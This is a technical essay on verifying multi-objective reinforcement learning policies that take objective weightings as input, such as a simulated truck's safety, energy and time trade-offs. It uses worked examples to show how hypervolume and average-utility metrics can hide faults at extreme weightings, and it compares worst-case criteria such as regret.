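# Verifying preference-conditioned AI behavior across the entire range of objective weightings

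## Policies that take objective weightings as input

A preference-conditioned policy is a decision rule for an AI agent that takes as input both the agent's observations and a list of numbers setting the relative importance of several objectives. A user who wants a faster or safer journey can change the numbers and get different behaviour from the same trained network. The idea belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from several reward signals instead of one. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) describes such a policy, trained to drive a tractor-trailer along a simulated three-lane highway with adjustable weights on safety, energy cost and the cost of the driver's time.

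They then ran the truck at 500 evenly spaced settings of the weights, with five episodes at each, and charted the trade-offs. The charts leave out every setting at which the truck had a collision, because a truck that crashes early incurs very little cost and would distort the trade-offs shown. This is reasonable for a chart of trade-offs, but someone who has to approve the truck for use needs to know about the missing settings most of all. Verifying a preference-conditioned policy over its whole range means showing that a property holds at every setting the policy accepts, including extreme ones that few users will choose and few tests will reach.

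### Several rewards, one return vector

The usual formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues describe in the field's standard introduction, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). At each time step the agent observes a state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a reward. The reward is a vector with one entry per objective, rather than the single number used in an ordinary Markov decision process. For the truck, the first entry is the revenue for arriving minus the cost of any collision. The second and third are the driver's pay and the cost of the electricity used during that time step, both counted as negative.

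A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. To score it, one adds up the reward vectors over an episode, usually shrinking later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and takes the average over many episodes:

J = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

J is the return vector. Its entries are unweighted, so the safety entry measures how much safety the policy delivers, without scaling that amount by the importance placed on safety. J is also an average, so single episodes can be far worse.

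Any two policies can be ranked on a single objective, but when there are several, one policy may be faster and another safer, and neither is better until someone decides how much each objective counts. That decision is unnecessary when one policy's return vector Pareto-dominates another's, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The sensible compromises form the Pareto front, which is the set of achievable return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates.

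### Weightings and the four-policy example

The most common way to pick a point on the front is with a weighting, a vector w of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The set of all weightings is a simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. The weight range is the set of weightings a policy accepts, normally the entire simplex. A corner is a region of the weight range where one objective has nearly all the weight, or where the safety weight is close to zero. Linear scalarization multiplies each entry of a return vector J by its weight and adds the results to get a single number, the scalarized return w·J. The best policy at w is the one with the highest scalarized return.

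For example, suppose a task has two objectives, speed and safety. Four policies define the best that any agent can do, and an agent may also mix them, for instance by tossing a coin before each episode to decide which one to follow. A single number w fixes the weighting, where w is the safety weight and 1 − w is the speed weight.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Scalarized return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
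| A | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10w | below 0.25 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 8 − 2w | 0.25 to 4/7 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 4 + 5w | 4/7 to 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10w | above 0.8 |

Setting neighbouring formulas equal gives the switch points. A and B tie when 10 − 10w = 8 − 2w, which gives w = 0.25. B and C tie at w = 4/7, or about 0.571, and C and D tie at w = 0.8.

The weight therefore gives rather coarse control. Moving it from 0.3 to 0.5 changes nothing, while moving it from 0.24 to 0.26 raises the safety return from 0 to 6. Larger problems behave the same way. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) built Minecart, a benchmark in which a cart mines two ores and burns fuel. Its weight range splits into seven regions, each with its own best policy. In one region, fuel matters so much that the cart should collect nothing. The jumps come from the linear rule.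 In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) proved that under a smooth non-linear rule, and with mild conditions on the weightings, each weighting has exactly one best return vector, which shifts continuously with the weighting.

A weight also has no meaning apart from the units of the rewards. If someone recorded safety in units a tenth the size, every safety figure would grow tenfold, and the switch from A to B would fall at about 0.03 instead of 0.25, with no change in the task or in anybody's values.

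Linear weightings can also miss compromises. For example, none of the four policies would dominate a fifth that returned (5.5, 7), but B or C would score higher at every weighting, so no user could reach the fifth policy by adjusting weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, describe such points as lying in local hollows of the front. Choosing randomly between B and C solves the problem here, because a suitable mixture returns (5.5, 7.875), which dominates the fifth policy. The hollows remain where random choice is unacceptable. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where patients would probably object to a doctor choosing their medicine at random.

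### Training one network for every weighting

Training a separate policy for each weighting of interest requires one training run per weighting, and the number of policies grows quickly with the number of objectives. Abels and colleagues instead gave a single deep network the weighting as an extra input. They trained it on each piece of experience under two weightings, the current one and a random earlier one, so that it would not forget how to act under earlier weightings. Yang and colleagues later trained one network for the whole range of weightings, using an update rule that lets experience gathered under one weighting improve behaviour under another.

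*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent way to train such a policy. Each episode uses a new, randomly drawn weighting. The policy network receives this weighting together with the state and picks actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the future return on each objective separately. The training algorithm compares these estimates with the actual rewards to measure how much better or worse than expected each action turned out on each objective. It then combines these measures using the episode's weighting and raises the probability of actions with a high total.

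The critic also needs the weighting as an input, even though it predicts unweighted returns. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the policy acts differently under different weightings, so the same state leads to different outcomes.

After training, the user can supply any weighting and change it mid-episode. De las Heras Molins and colleagues had an agent play Tetris with its weight split equally between dropping pieces quickly and making combos. Halfway through the game they moved all the weight to rotating pieces, and after a short lag the agent began rotating them far more often.

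None of this ensures that the policy behaves well at any given weighting. The network learns from the weightings it sees in training and generalizes to the rest. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that in humanoid robots, raising a weight may produce little of the intended change or may disturb something else.

Suppose a network trained on the four-policy task acts optimally for every safety weight up to 0.9, but above 0.9 it follows policy E = (1, 2). B and C both beat E on speed and on safety. Users who put more than 0.9 of the weight on safety get a safety return of 2, when the optimal policy, D, would give them 10. Tests at weights of 0.9 or below would not reveal the fault.

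### Why keep safety as its own objective

Hayes and colleagues object to fixing the weights in advance and training on a single reward, because this makes the engineer guess at trade-offs that other people should decide and hides the reasons for what the agent does. A robot trained on a single reward can explain why it smashed a vase only by reporting that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, which gives a person a specific trade-off to dispute.

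*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adds that an agent that has learned about every objective can adapt almost immediately when priorities change. The paper responds to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that maximising a reward is enough for intelligence and that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, raises a similar doubt, asking whether a vector of values plus a rule for combining them is anything more than one complicated objective. The commenter answers that the vector still has two advantages: people can inspect it, and they can change the rule while the agent is running. Preference-conditioned policies are designed to let people change the rule, and being able to inspect the vector makes it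 possible to check those policies, because nobody can test the safety return from the total alone.

Keeping safety separate does not protect it, however. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a loss of safety unless safety has all the weight. At w = 0.2, A's two extra units of speed over B outweigh the six units of safety it gives up. For some hazards, no such trade is acceptable. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. No single-number reward can express that preference. It takes two numbers, with safety compared first and the second number used only to break ties.

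Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that treating safety as one more weighted objective does not in general guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the weighting. They instead impose explicit limits on safety costs and optimise the other objectives within those limits. Some designs use both approaches. Pathare and colleagues give safety an adjustable weight and add a rule-based filter that blocks any lane change without sufficient gaps to the surrounding vehicles. The filter does not depend on the weighting, so it still applies when a user sets the safety weight to zero.

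### Three claims about every weighting

J(w) denotes the return vector of a preference-conditioned policy run at weighting w. Researchers usually score such a policy by hypervolume or expected utility, each of which summarizes the whole range of weightings in one number. Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that the policy's returns dominate, measured from a reference point. Expected utility is the scalarized return averaged over weightings. A verifier may want to establish any of three stronger claims.

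- **A safety floor holds.** The unweighted safety return never falls below a stated minimum, at any weighting.
- **Utility loss stays below a bound.** Utility loss at w is the best achievable scalarized return minus the one the policy gets, w·J(w). It measures how badly the policy serves a user who meant what the weighting expressed.
- **Safety is monotone in its weight.** Raising the safety weight never lowers the safety return. A pair of weightings where the one with more safety weight gives less safety is an inversion.

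When there are more than two objectives, the third claim refers to a stated path through the weight range, because the effect of adding weight to safety may depend on whether that weight is taken from energy or from speed. Huang and colleagues, for example, raise one weight and keep the others in fixed proportion. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call monotonicity a "natural (yet often implicit)" assumption, and most people probably expect it of a control marked "safety".

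The three claims are easy to confuse, so we compare four policies in the four-policy example, with a floor of 5 and a maximum allowed utility loss of 2. The first is optimal everywhere. The second ignores the weighting and always follows C. The third follows B up to w = 0.5, then C up to 4/7, then B again up to 0.6, and acts optimally from there on. The fourth is the faulty policy.

| Policy | Lowest safety return | Largest utility loss | Inversion |
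|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0, below w = 0.25 | 0 | none |
| Always C | 9 | 6, at w = 0 | none |
| B and C swapped near 4/7 | 6 | 2, at w = 0 | safety drops from 9 to 6 at 4/7 |
| Faulty | 0, below w = 0.25 | 8, at w = 1 | safety drops from 10 to 2 at 0.9 |

Each of the first three policies satisfies two of the claims and violates the third. The optimal policy violates the floor because it follows the weighting of a user who cares little about safety. Always following C is safe and monotone, but useless to users who want speed. Users of the swapped policy lose little near the swap, at most 0.5, because B and C are nearly tied there, but a user who raises the safety weight from 0.55 to 0.58 gets less safety.

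The faulty policy breaks all three, but a verifier who looked only at the lowest safety return could not tell it from the optimal policy. That return is 0 for both policies, and it occurs when speed has nearly all the weight. The fault is at the other end of the range, where a safety return of 2 is very bad for the user but still higher than what A delivers.

The claims can also conflict. At w = 0 only speed counts, and following A alone gives a speed of 10. The fastest way to keep an average safety return of 5 is to follow B in five episodes out of six and A in the sixth, which gives a speed of about 8.33. Any policy that meets the floor must therefore lose at least 1.67 at that weighting, so no amount of training could satisfy a specification that required both a floor of 5 and a utility loss below 1. The mixture also meets the floor only on average, because the expected safety return is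 0 in the episodes where the agent follows A.

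## Why hypervolume and average utility hide badly served weightings

Researchers score a preference-conditioned policy on the return vectors it produces at many weightings. Most of the metrics come from multi-objective optimization, where an algorithm produces a set of solutions and a person picks one. Users of a preference-conditioned policy supply a weighting instead of picking from the set, and they get the behavior the policy produces for that weighting, even if the same policy would have served them better under a different one.

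### How the scores work

Hypervolume is the score that papers report most often. With two objectives, each return vector forms a rectangle with a reference point, which is a chosen point worse than the results of interest. Hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. A common rule, given in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), puts the reference point a tenth of each objective's range beyond the worst value on the front. Speed and safety both run from 0 to 10 in the four-policy example, so the rule gives (−1, −1). The covered area then splits into four vertical strips:

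| Speed from | to | Policy that sets the height | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | D | 11 | 11 |
| 0 | 4 | C | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | B | 7 | 28 |
| 8 | 10 | A | 1 | 2 |

The total is 81. The faulty policy from the previous section, which follows E = (1, 2) when the safety weight exceeds 0.9, also scores 81. It still produces A, B, C and D at other weightings, and E lies inside the area they cover. A policy that never learned D and followed C instead would score 80.

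Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring solutions are, and lower is better. It is calculated by sorting the returns for each objective, adding up the squared gaps between neighbours across all objectives, and dividing by the number of solutions minus one. The speeds 0, 4, 8 and 10 give 16 + 16 + 4 = 36, the safety returns give 46, and 82 divided by 3 is 27.3. If the policy loses A, sparsity improves to 21, even though users who want only speed are worse off. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that sparsity can mislead in this way when the sets differ in size.

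Expected utility takes the user into account. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed it because the usual metrics did not directly express how much a user would gain. They had in mind an algorithm that outputs a set F of solutions, from which each user takes the best one. Averaging over weightings gives

best-in-set expected utility = E_w[ max over v in F of w·v ]

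Several later papers use the same name for a different quantity, the average of what the policy achieved when given each weighting:

as-executed expected utility = E_w[ w·J(w) ]

If all safety weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the optimal policy scores 7.99 on both the best-in-set and as-executed versions of average utility. The faulty policy also scores 7.99 on the best-in-set version, because its set includes D and the formula assigns D to every weighting for which D is best. It scores 7.24 on the as-executed version.

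Readers need to check which formula a paper used, because they cannot tell from its citations. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define the best-in-set formula and warn that it overstates what a preference-conditioned policy will achieve, but Huang and colleagues cite them for the as-executed formula. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the as-executed formula, but credits it to Zintgraf and colleagues.

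Cosine similarity compares each weighting with the return vector it produced:

cos(w, J) = w·J(w) / (|w| |J(w)|)

The cosine similarity between the returns and the weights equals 1 when the two are proportional. The length of the return vector cancels out, so a policy that earned a tenth of the optimal return on every objective would get the same score as the optimal policy. The score also doesn't show which objective a policy favours too much. At equal weights, returns of (8, 6) and (6, 8) score the same, although one favours speed and the other safety.

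The table below gives all of these scores for four policies. The reversed policy treats a safety weight of w as 1 − w, so someone who asks only for safety gets A.

| Policy | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Best-in-set utility | As-executed utility | Mean cosine | Safety at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 81 | 27.3 | 7.99 | 7.99 | 0.988 | 10 |
| Faulty | 81 | 27.3 | 7.99 | 7.24 | 0.980 | 2 |
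| Never learned D | 80 | 32.5 | 7.89 | 7.89 | 0.980 | 9 |
| Reversed | 81 | 27.3 | 7.99 | 3.98 | 0.53 | 0 |

Hypervolume, sparsity and best-in-set utility all rank the faulty policy above the one that never learned D, and mean cosine scores them equally. But a user who wants only safety would get 2 from the faulty policy and 9 from the other.

### Why a badly served corner leaves so little trace

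Hypervolume, sparsity and best-in-set utility depend only on the set of return vectors, not on which weighting produced each one. Shuffling the weightings therefore leaves all three scores unchanged, which is why the reversed policy gets a perfect result on each. The effect can be just as strong in trained agents. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that an agent that ignored the weights had the highest hypervolume in two of their three games.

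For the faulty policy, the two versions of expected utility differ by about 0.76. An engineer could recover all of that loss without retraining by adding a rule that feeds the network a safety weight of 0.85 whenever a user asks for more than 0.9. The policy that never learned D has no gap, because it already gives every user the best of the behaviors it learned.

A policy can have a high hypervolume without responding to the weighting. Huang and colleagues, who trained simulated humanoids on five style objectives, reason that a policy unaffected by the weighting would earn about 0.5 on each normalized objective and so have a hypervolume of about 0.5⁵, or 0.03. Their policies scored 0.10 or more, which they take as evidence that the policies respond to preferences. But a policy that ignored the weighting and earned 0.64 on each objective would score about 0.11. Their separate tests, in which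 they raised one weight at a time and observed the returns, are better evidence.

**Dominated outcomes do not affect hypervolume.** E adds nothing to the hypervolume because B and C beat it on both objectives. A policy that followed E at almost every weighting, and A, B, C and D at one tested weighting each, would still have a hypervolume of 81. Many real failures are dominated in the same way. Huang and colleagues give a humanoid no further reward after it falls, so an early fall produces low returns on every objective. Such a fall does not change the hypervolume as long as the robot walked well at some other weighting.

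**Solutions at the extremes of the front often add little hypervolume, depending on the reference point.** De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe hypervolume as biased towards the middle of the front, while Hayes and colleagues warn that one new solution at an extreme can increase it greatly. Both effects can occur. The table shows how much hypervolume falls in the four-policy example when one policy is removed, for three reference points.

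| Lost policy | Share of weightings it serves best | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (−1, −1) | Reference (−30, −30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| B | 32% | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| C | 23% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 20% | 0 | 1 | 30 |

B and C each have neighbours on both sides, which fix the size of the area that each covers alone. The area that only D covers is a strip one unit high, because D's safety return exceeds C's by one, and its width is the distance between D's speed return and the reference point's. With the reference point at (−1, −1), D accounts for about 1% of the hypervolume, even though it is the best policy for a fifth of the weight range. With the reference point at (0, 0), D accounts for none of it, because its speed return is 0 and the strip has no width.

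**Evaluators are free to choose the reference point and the scaling.** Moving the reference point can reverse a ranking. The pair B and C has a larger hypervolume than the pair A and D when measured from (−1, −1), at 78 to 21, but a smaller one from (−30, −30), at 1,470 to 1,500. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives a similar case in which one set has the smaller hypervolume, at 11 to 19, but the larger one, at 96 to 94, when the reference point is more distant.

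Researchers rarely know the true front, so they often set the reference point, the scaling of the objectives or both from the pooled results of the algorithms they are comparing. An algorithm's score can then change when someone adds a competitor to the study. If one competitor is much better than the rest, the others may fall entirely outside the reference region and score zero.

The resulting numbers are also hard to interpret. Hayes and colleagues trained policies for a dam that had to supply water without causing floods. In one training iteration, expected utility nearly doubled, while hypervolume rose by 30%.

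**Averages dilute small regions.** As-executed utility keeps the link between weighting and outcome, so the fault lowers it from 7.99 to 7.24. But many different patterns of loss could produce the same drop. A policy that lowered every user's utility by 0.76 would have the same score as the faulty one, which leaves nine users in ten unaffected and lowers utility for the rest by an average of about 7.6.

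The more objectives there are, the less a failure at extreme weightings lowers the average. If all weightings are equally likely, the share that put more than 0.9 on safety is 10% with two objectives, 1% with three and 0.01% with five. With five objectives, a policy could fail completely at those weightings and the average would fall by roughly one part in ten thousand. Variation between training runs is much larger. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulators, expected utility ranged from 0.56 to 0.76 across methods, with standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.029 between runs.

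The measured loss from the fault also depends on the distribution of weightings. Huang and colleagues draw weightings from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, which favours lopsided weightings. For two objectives, it puts about 20% of them above a safety weight of 0.9, compared with 10% under a uniform distribution, and the loss roughly doubles from 0.76 to about 1.58. If the distribution reflected users who never went above 0.9, the loss would be zero. Hayes and colleagues accept that expected utility is only meaningful with a good prior over users, which a developer may not have before release.

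### The case for hypervolume

Hypervolume remains popular because it respects Pareto dominance between sets. Suppose that for every return vector in set Y, set X has one at least as good on every objective, and that the reverse is not true. X's rectangles then cover everything Y's cover and more, so X has the larger hypervolume, provided the reference point is far enough out. *R2 v2* (2024) notes that only hypervolume and metrics based on it had previously been shown to have this property, and develops an alternative that has it for two objectives.

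Best-in-set utility with linear weightings does not have this property. Adding the compromise (5.5, 7) from the previous section to the four policies raises hypervolume by 1.5 but leaves expected utility unchanged, because no linear weighting would select it. This difference favours hypervolume if users may have non-linear preferences and random mixing is unacceptable. If users choose by linear weightings, it counts against hypervolume, because a compromise no user would select raises the score more than D, which adds only 1. Hayes and colleagues consider hypervolume inapplicable in that case.

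Hypervolume's other advantage is that nobody has to specify weights or a distribution of users, but it is still implicitly an average. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) proves that hypervolume equals the average, over random ways of scoring a solution, of the best score in the set. Geometrically, one draws rays from the reference point in random directions, measures how far each travels before leaving the covered region, raises that length to the power of the number of objectives, and averages the results. As with best-in-set utility, one takes the maximum before averaging. Hypervolume therefore depends on assumptions about users, which are set by the reference point and the scaling.

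Hypervolume measures the range of trade-offs a network can produce for someone who finds the right input. This is useful for comparing training methods, and a low score is a warning, because relabelling the inputs cannot supply an outcome the network never produces. A high score is much weaker evidence, because a network can score 80 out of a possible 81 with an extreme missing, and the reversed policy can score the full 81.

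### GraphAllocBench

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of test problems and two extra metrics specifically for preference-conditioned policies. The problems take place in a simplified city that must divide resources such as water, food and labour among competing demands, each of which needs a certain combination of resources. At every step the agent sees the current allocation and the weighting, then adds or removes one unit of production for some demand, or does nothing. The objectives are functions of the final production levels, and the designers can shape these functions to make the Pareto front smooth, broken or hollow.

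Of the 19 problems, the baseline has two demands, two objectives and a smooth front. Others add objectives that oscillate or jump, more demands, up to five objectives with sparse rewards, or randomly generated dependencies between resources and demands. The three largest have 100 demands, 100 resources and five objectives.

Jiang and colleagues run each policy on an evenly spaced grid of weightings. When they can enumerate every possible allocation, they divide the policy's hypervolume by the highest achievable hypervolume. They place the reference point at the origin because no objective can be negative. An outcome that scores zero on any objective therefore adds no volume, as with A and D above, however well it serves a user who does not care about that objective.

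Their two additional metrics address separate weaknesses of hypervolume:

- **The proportion of non-dominated solutions** is the share of tested weightings whose outcome is not dominated by the policy's own outcome at another weighting. It needs no knowledge of the true front.
- **The ordering score** measures whether raising a weight raises the matching return. For each objective, the test raises its weight from 0 to 1 in steps, fills in the other weights at random and computes the Spearman rank correlation between the order of the steps and the order of the returns. The correlation is rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] and averaged over objectives and repetitions. A score of 1 means perfect order, 0.5 no relation and 0 complete reversal.

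Of the four training methods compared on the 16 smaller problems, Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on ten, but the methods often ranked differently on the other metrics. The table compares Pareto Set Learning with the paper's own method, which is based on the standard algorithm PPO, on problem 5c, which has randomly generated objectives.

| Method | Hypervolume ratio | Non-dominated share | Ordering score |
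|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto Set Learning | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| PPO-based method | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The Pareto Set Learning policy scored slightly higher on hypervolume, but at nearly three-quarters of the weightings, its outcome was dominated by one it produced at another weighting. On another problem, 4a, it reached 99% of the best possible hypervolume even though its non-dominated share was only 0.22.

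A method can also score well on ordering but poorly on hypervolume. On problem 1c, where the front is hollow and rewards are sparse, PD-MORL had an ordering score of 0.94 but only 14% of the achievable hypervolume. Its returns moved in the right direction as the weighting changed, but the set of outcomes was poor. Jiang and colleagues caution that each result rests on five training runs, with large variation on the hardest problems, so small differences between methods mean little.

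The clearest conflict came from the large graphs. There they trained the same PPO-based method with three kinds of network: an ordinary multilayer network, and two graph networks that process the links between resources and demands directly. One graph network combined information from across the graph using fixed averages and maxima, and the other learned what to attend to. These are the results for the first large problem:

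| Network | Hypervolume (millions) | Non-dominated share | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | 3.6 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Graph network, fixed pooling | 9.3 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Graph network, learned attention | 14.2 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Hypervolume almost quadrupled while the ordering score fell from 0.86 to 0.67, which corresponds to a drop in rank correlation from about 0.72 to 0.34. The pattern held on all three large problems and was most extreme on the last, where hypervolume rose from 7.9 million to 33.7 million and the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.54, barely above the 0.5 that indicates no correlation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the multilayer network may find solutions that follow the weighting well but are further from the best available.

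Differences in hypervolume look larger than the differences in return behind them, because in five dimensions a return vector that is 32% higher on every objective has about four times the volume. The best achievable hypervolume is also unknown for these problems, so it is unclear how close 14.2 million is to it. The low non-dominated shares are worrying for all three networks. At 80% or more of the tested weightings, the policy's returns were Pareto-dominated by its returns at some other weighting, meaning they were worse on at least one objective and better on none.

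High hypervolume sometimes comes with poor control, but not always. Huang and colleagues raised the weight on one objective and measured the unintended change in the others. In one of their two simulators, the method with about three times the hypervolume of its rivals caused more than twice as much unintended change. In the other simulator, the method with the highest hypervolume caused the least.

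The new metrics detect some of the faults in the four-policy example. With eleven evenly spaced weightings, the faulty policy's non-dominated share is 10 out of 11 and its ordering score is about 0.92. The reversed policy has a perfect non-dominated share, because every outcome it produces is on the front, but its ordering score is close to 0.

However, both metrics are still averages over a sample. The policy that swaps B and C near 4/7 gives more safety at weightings between 0.5 and 4/7 than at those just above 4/7, but it gets a perfect score on both metrics because none of the eleven weightings falls in that range. Averaging over objectives can also hide a fault that shows up in every sweep. In a five-objective problem, a policy that ordered four objectives perfectly and safety exactly backwards would have an ordering score of 0.8, higher than either graph network achieved on the large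 problems.

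## Choosing what counts as the worst case

A verifier can look for the weighting where a policy does worst instead of averaging over weightings. Which weighting is worst depends on what the verifier measures, and there are at least four options. In the formulas, V(w) is the best achievable scalarized return at weighting w, so utility loss is V(w) − w·J(w).

| Quantity | Formula | Claim it tests |
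|---|---|---|
| Lowest scalarized return | min over w of w·J(w) | none |
| Maximum utility loss | max over w of V(w) − w·J(w) | utility loss stays below a bound |
| Lowest safety return | min over w of the safety entry of J(w) | a safety floor holds |
| Tail average (CVaR) | mean of w·J(w) over the tenth of weightings where it is lowest | none |

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is a measure from finance. No row tests monotonicity, because detecting an inversion requires comparing two weightings.

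The four quantities can lead to very different judgments of the same policy. The next table applies them to the four-policy example, with all safety weights equally likely. At safety weights above 0.9, the faulty policy follows E = (1, 2), while a new variant with a milder fault returns (6, 7).

| Policy | Lowest scalarized return | Maximum utility loss | Lowest safety return | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
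| Optimal | 6.86, at w = 4/7 | 0 | 0 | 6.93 |
| Milder fault | 6.86, at w = 4/7 | 3, at w = 1 | 0 | 6.91 |
| Faulty | 1.9, just above w = 0.9 | 8, at w = 1 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Always C | 4, at w = 0 | 6, at w = 0 | 9 | 4.25 |

### Low returns are a poor alarm

A search for the lowest scalarized return easily finds the original fault, since nothing else in the range scores near 1.9. It misses the milder fault because of the shape of V(w).

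Each policy's scalarized return is a straight line when plotted against w, and V(w) is the highest of these lines at each point. The highest of a set of straight lines is always convex, or bowl-shaped. In the example, V(w) starts at 10 when only speed counts, falls to 6.86 at w = 4/7 and climbs back to 10 when only safety counts. Users in the middle want both and have to compromise. A perfect policy therefore scores lowest at 4/7, even though it makes no mistake there.

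When w is above 0.9, the policy with the milder fault scores 6 + w, which is at least 6.9. The search returns the weighting 4/7, and an engineer who inspects the policy there finds nothing wrong. But a user who wants only safety gets 7 when 10 was available. At that user's weighting, a policy can fall up to 3.14 short of the available 10 before its score drops below the score at 4/7.

V(w) can be lowest at a corner, where one objective has all the weight, rather than in the middle. Electricity and the driver's pay are negative returns for the truck from the first section, so even a perfect truck scores below zero at either of those corners. A search for low returns would tend to pick them however well the truck drove.

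For example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use a language model's lowest scalarized return to measure how well it serves its worst-served preference. In the four-policy example, though, the optimal policy gets its lowest return at a weighting it serves perfectly.

### Return or regret?

People who search for other kinds of bad conditions face the same choice. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, looked for network conditions in which learned controllers fail. Earlier tools had searched for conditions that minimized the controller's reward, and often turned up outages in which no controller could have done well. Hè and colleagues searched for high regret instead:

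regret = (return of the best policy under these conditions) − (return of the controller under the same conditions)

This is utility loss with network conditions in place of weightings. One case is a fast link that occasionally drops data. Sage, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends, achieved 94% less throughput there than BBR, a conventional algorithm. BBR's result shows that the link was usable, so Sage's failure was avoidable. For three controllers, which handled video streaming, sending rates and sharing jobs among servers, the search found conditions where the controller performed 43% to 64% worse than a reference policy.

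The definition of the worst case also matters in training. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents to work with unfamiliar partners while an adversary chose the partners. An adversary that minimizes return may choose partners with whom no policy can score, and the agent then learns nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose such partners, because every policy has zero regret with them.

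They compared the two approaches in a three-round prisoner's dilemma against nine partner strategies, such as always defecting and tit-for-tat. These are the scores against the training partners:

| Agent | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the highest worst-case return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Trained for the lowest worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
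| Random play | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 |

The agent that was trained on return learned to play against a partner who always defects. It got the best possible result against that partner but never learned how to play with a cooperative one, and its largest regret was higher than that of random play.

Villin and colleagues prefer return when avoiding results below some threshold matters more than anything else, as with casualties in surgery. Regret is also harder to calculate, because it requires the best response to every partner. In a cooking game, they had to estimate those best responses by further training. Training on return can also work better even when the goal is low regret. On a set of benchmark scenarios for that game, the agent trained on return had a lowest return of 225 and a largest regret of 118, compared with 149 and 187 for the agent trained on regret.

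The argument about thresholds does not justify using the lowest scalarized return as the worst case, however. In the cooking game, a return of 100 means the same thing whoever the partner is. But a scalarized return of 7 means seven units of speed at w = 0 and seven units of safety at w = 1, so no single threshold makes sense for both. The unweighted safety return does keep its meaning across weightings, so if some outcomes are unacceptable in absolute terms, that is a reason to set a floor on it.

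### Utility loss needs a reference

Outside small examples, verifiers rarely know V(w), so they compare the policy with a reference that they hope is close to the best. Hè and colleagues use whichever of several standard algorithms does best under the conditions in question. No reference can beat the true optimum, so the estimated regret is never higher than the true regret. They also prove a limit on how much the search can miss:

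true worst regret ≤ true regret at the conditions found + ε + δ

Here ε is the search error, the gap between the highest estimated regret and the estimated regret under the conditions the search found. The reference error, δ, is how far the reference falls short of the optimum under the truly worst conditions.

With a weak reference, a verifier can therefore prove that a policy's loss is large but not that it is small. With the milder fault at w = 1, for example, the policy scores 7 and the true loss is 3. If the verifier's references are A and B, the better one scores 6, so the estimated loss is −1 and the search finds no fault anywhere. Adding C raises the estimate to 2, and adding D raises it to the correct 3.

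The policy itself is the easiest reference to obtain. A verifier can collect the return vectors from every tested weighting and check whether any of them would have served a given user better than the one that user got. This check finds the full loss of 8 in the faulty policy, because that policy still produces D at other weightings. It finds no loss in the policy that never learned D, although that policy loses 1 at w = 1.

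A reference can also be too strong. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) compared rules for allocating donor hearts with the best allocation in hindsight. On a measure of value they built from people's stated preferences, current US rules achieved 66% of that optimum and their own policy achieved 95%. Real policies cannot know which hearts and patients will arrive later, so this comparison overstates the avoidable loss. It is still useful as an upper bound, because it shows that no achievable policy could improve on theirs by more than about 5% of the hindsight optimum.

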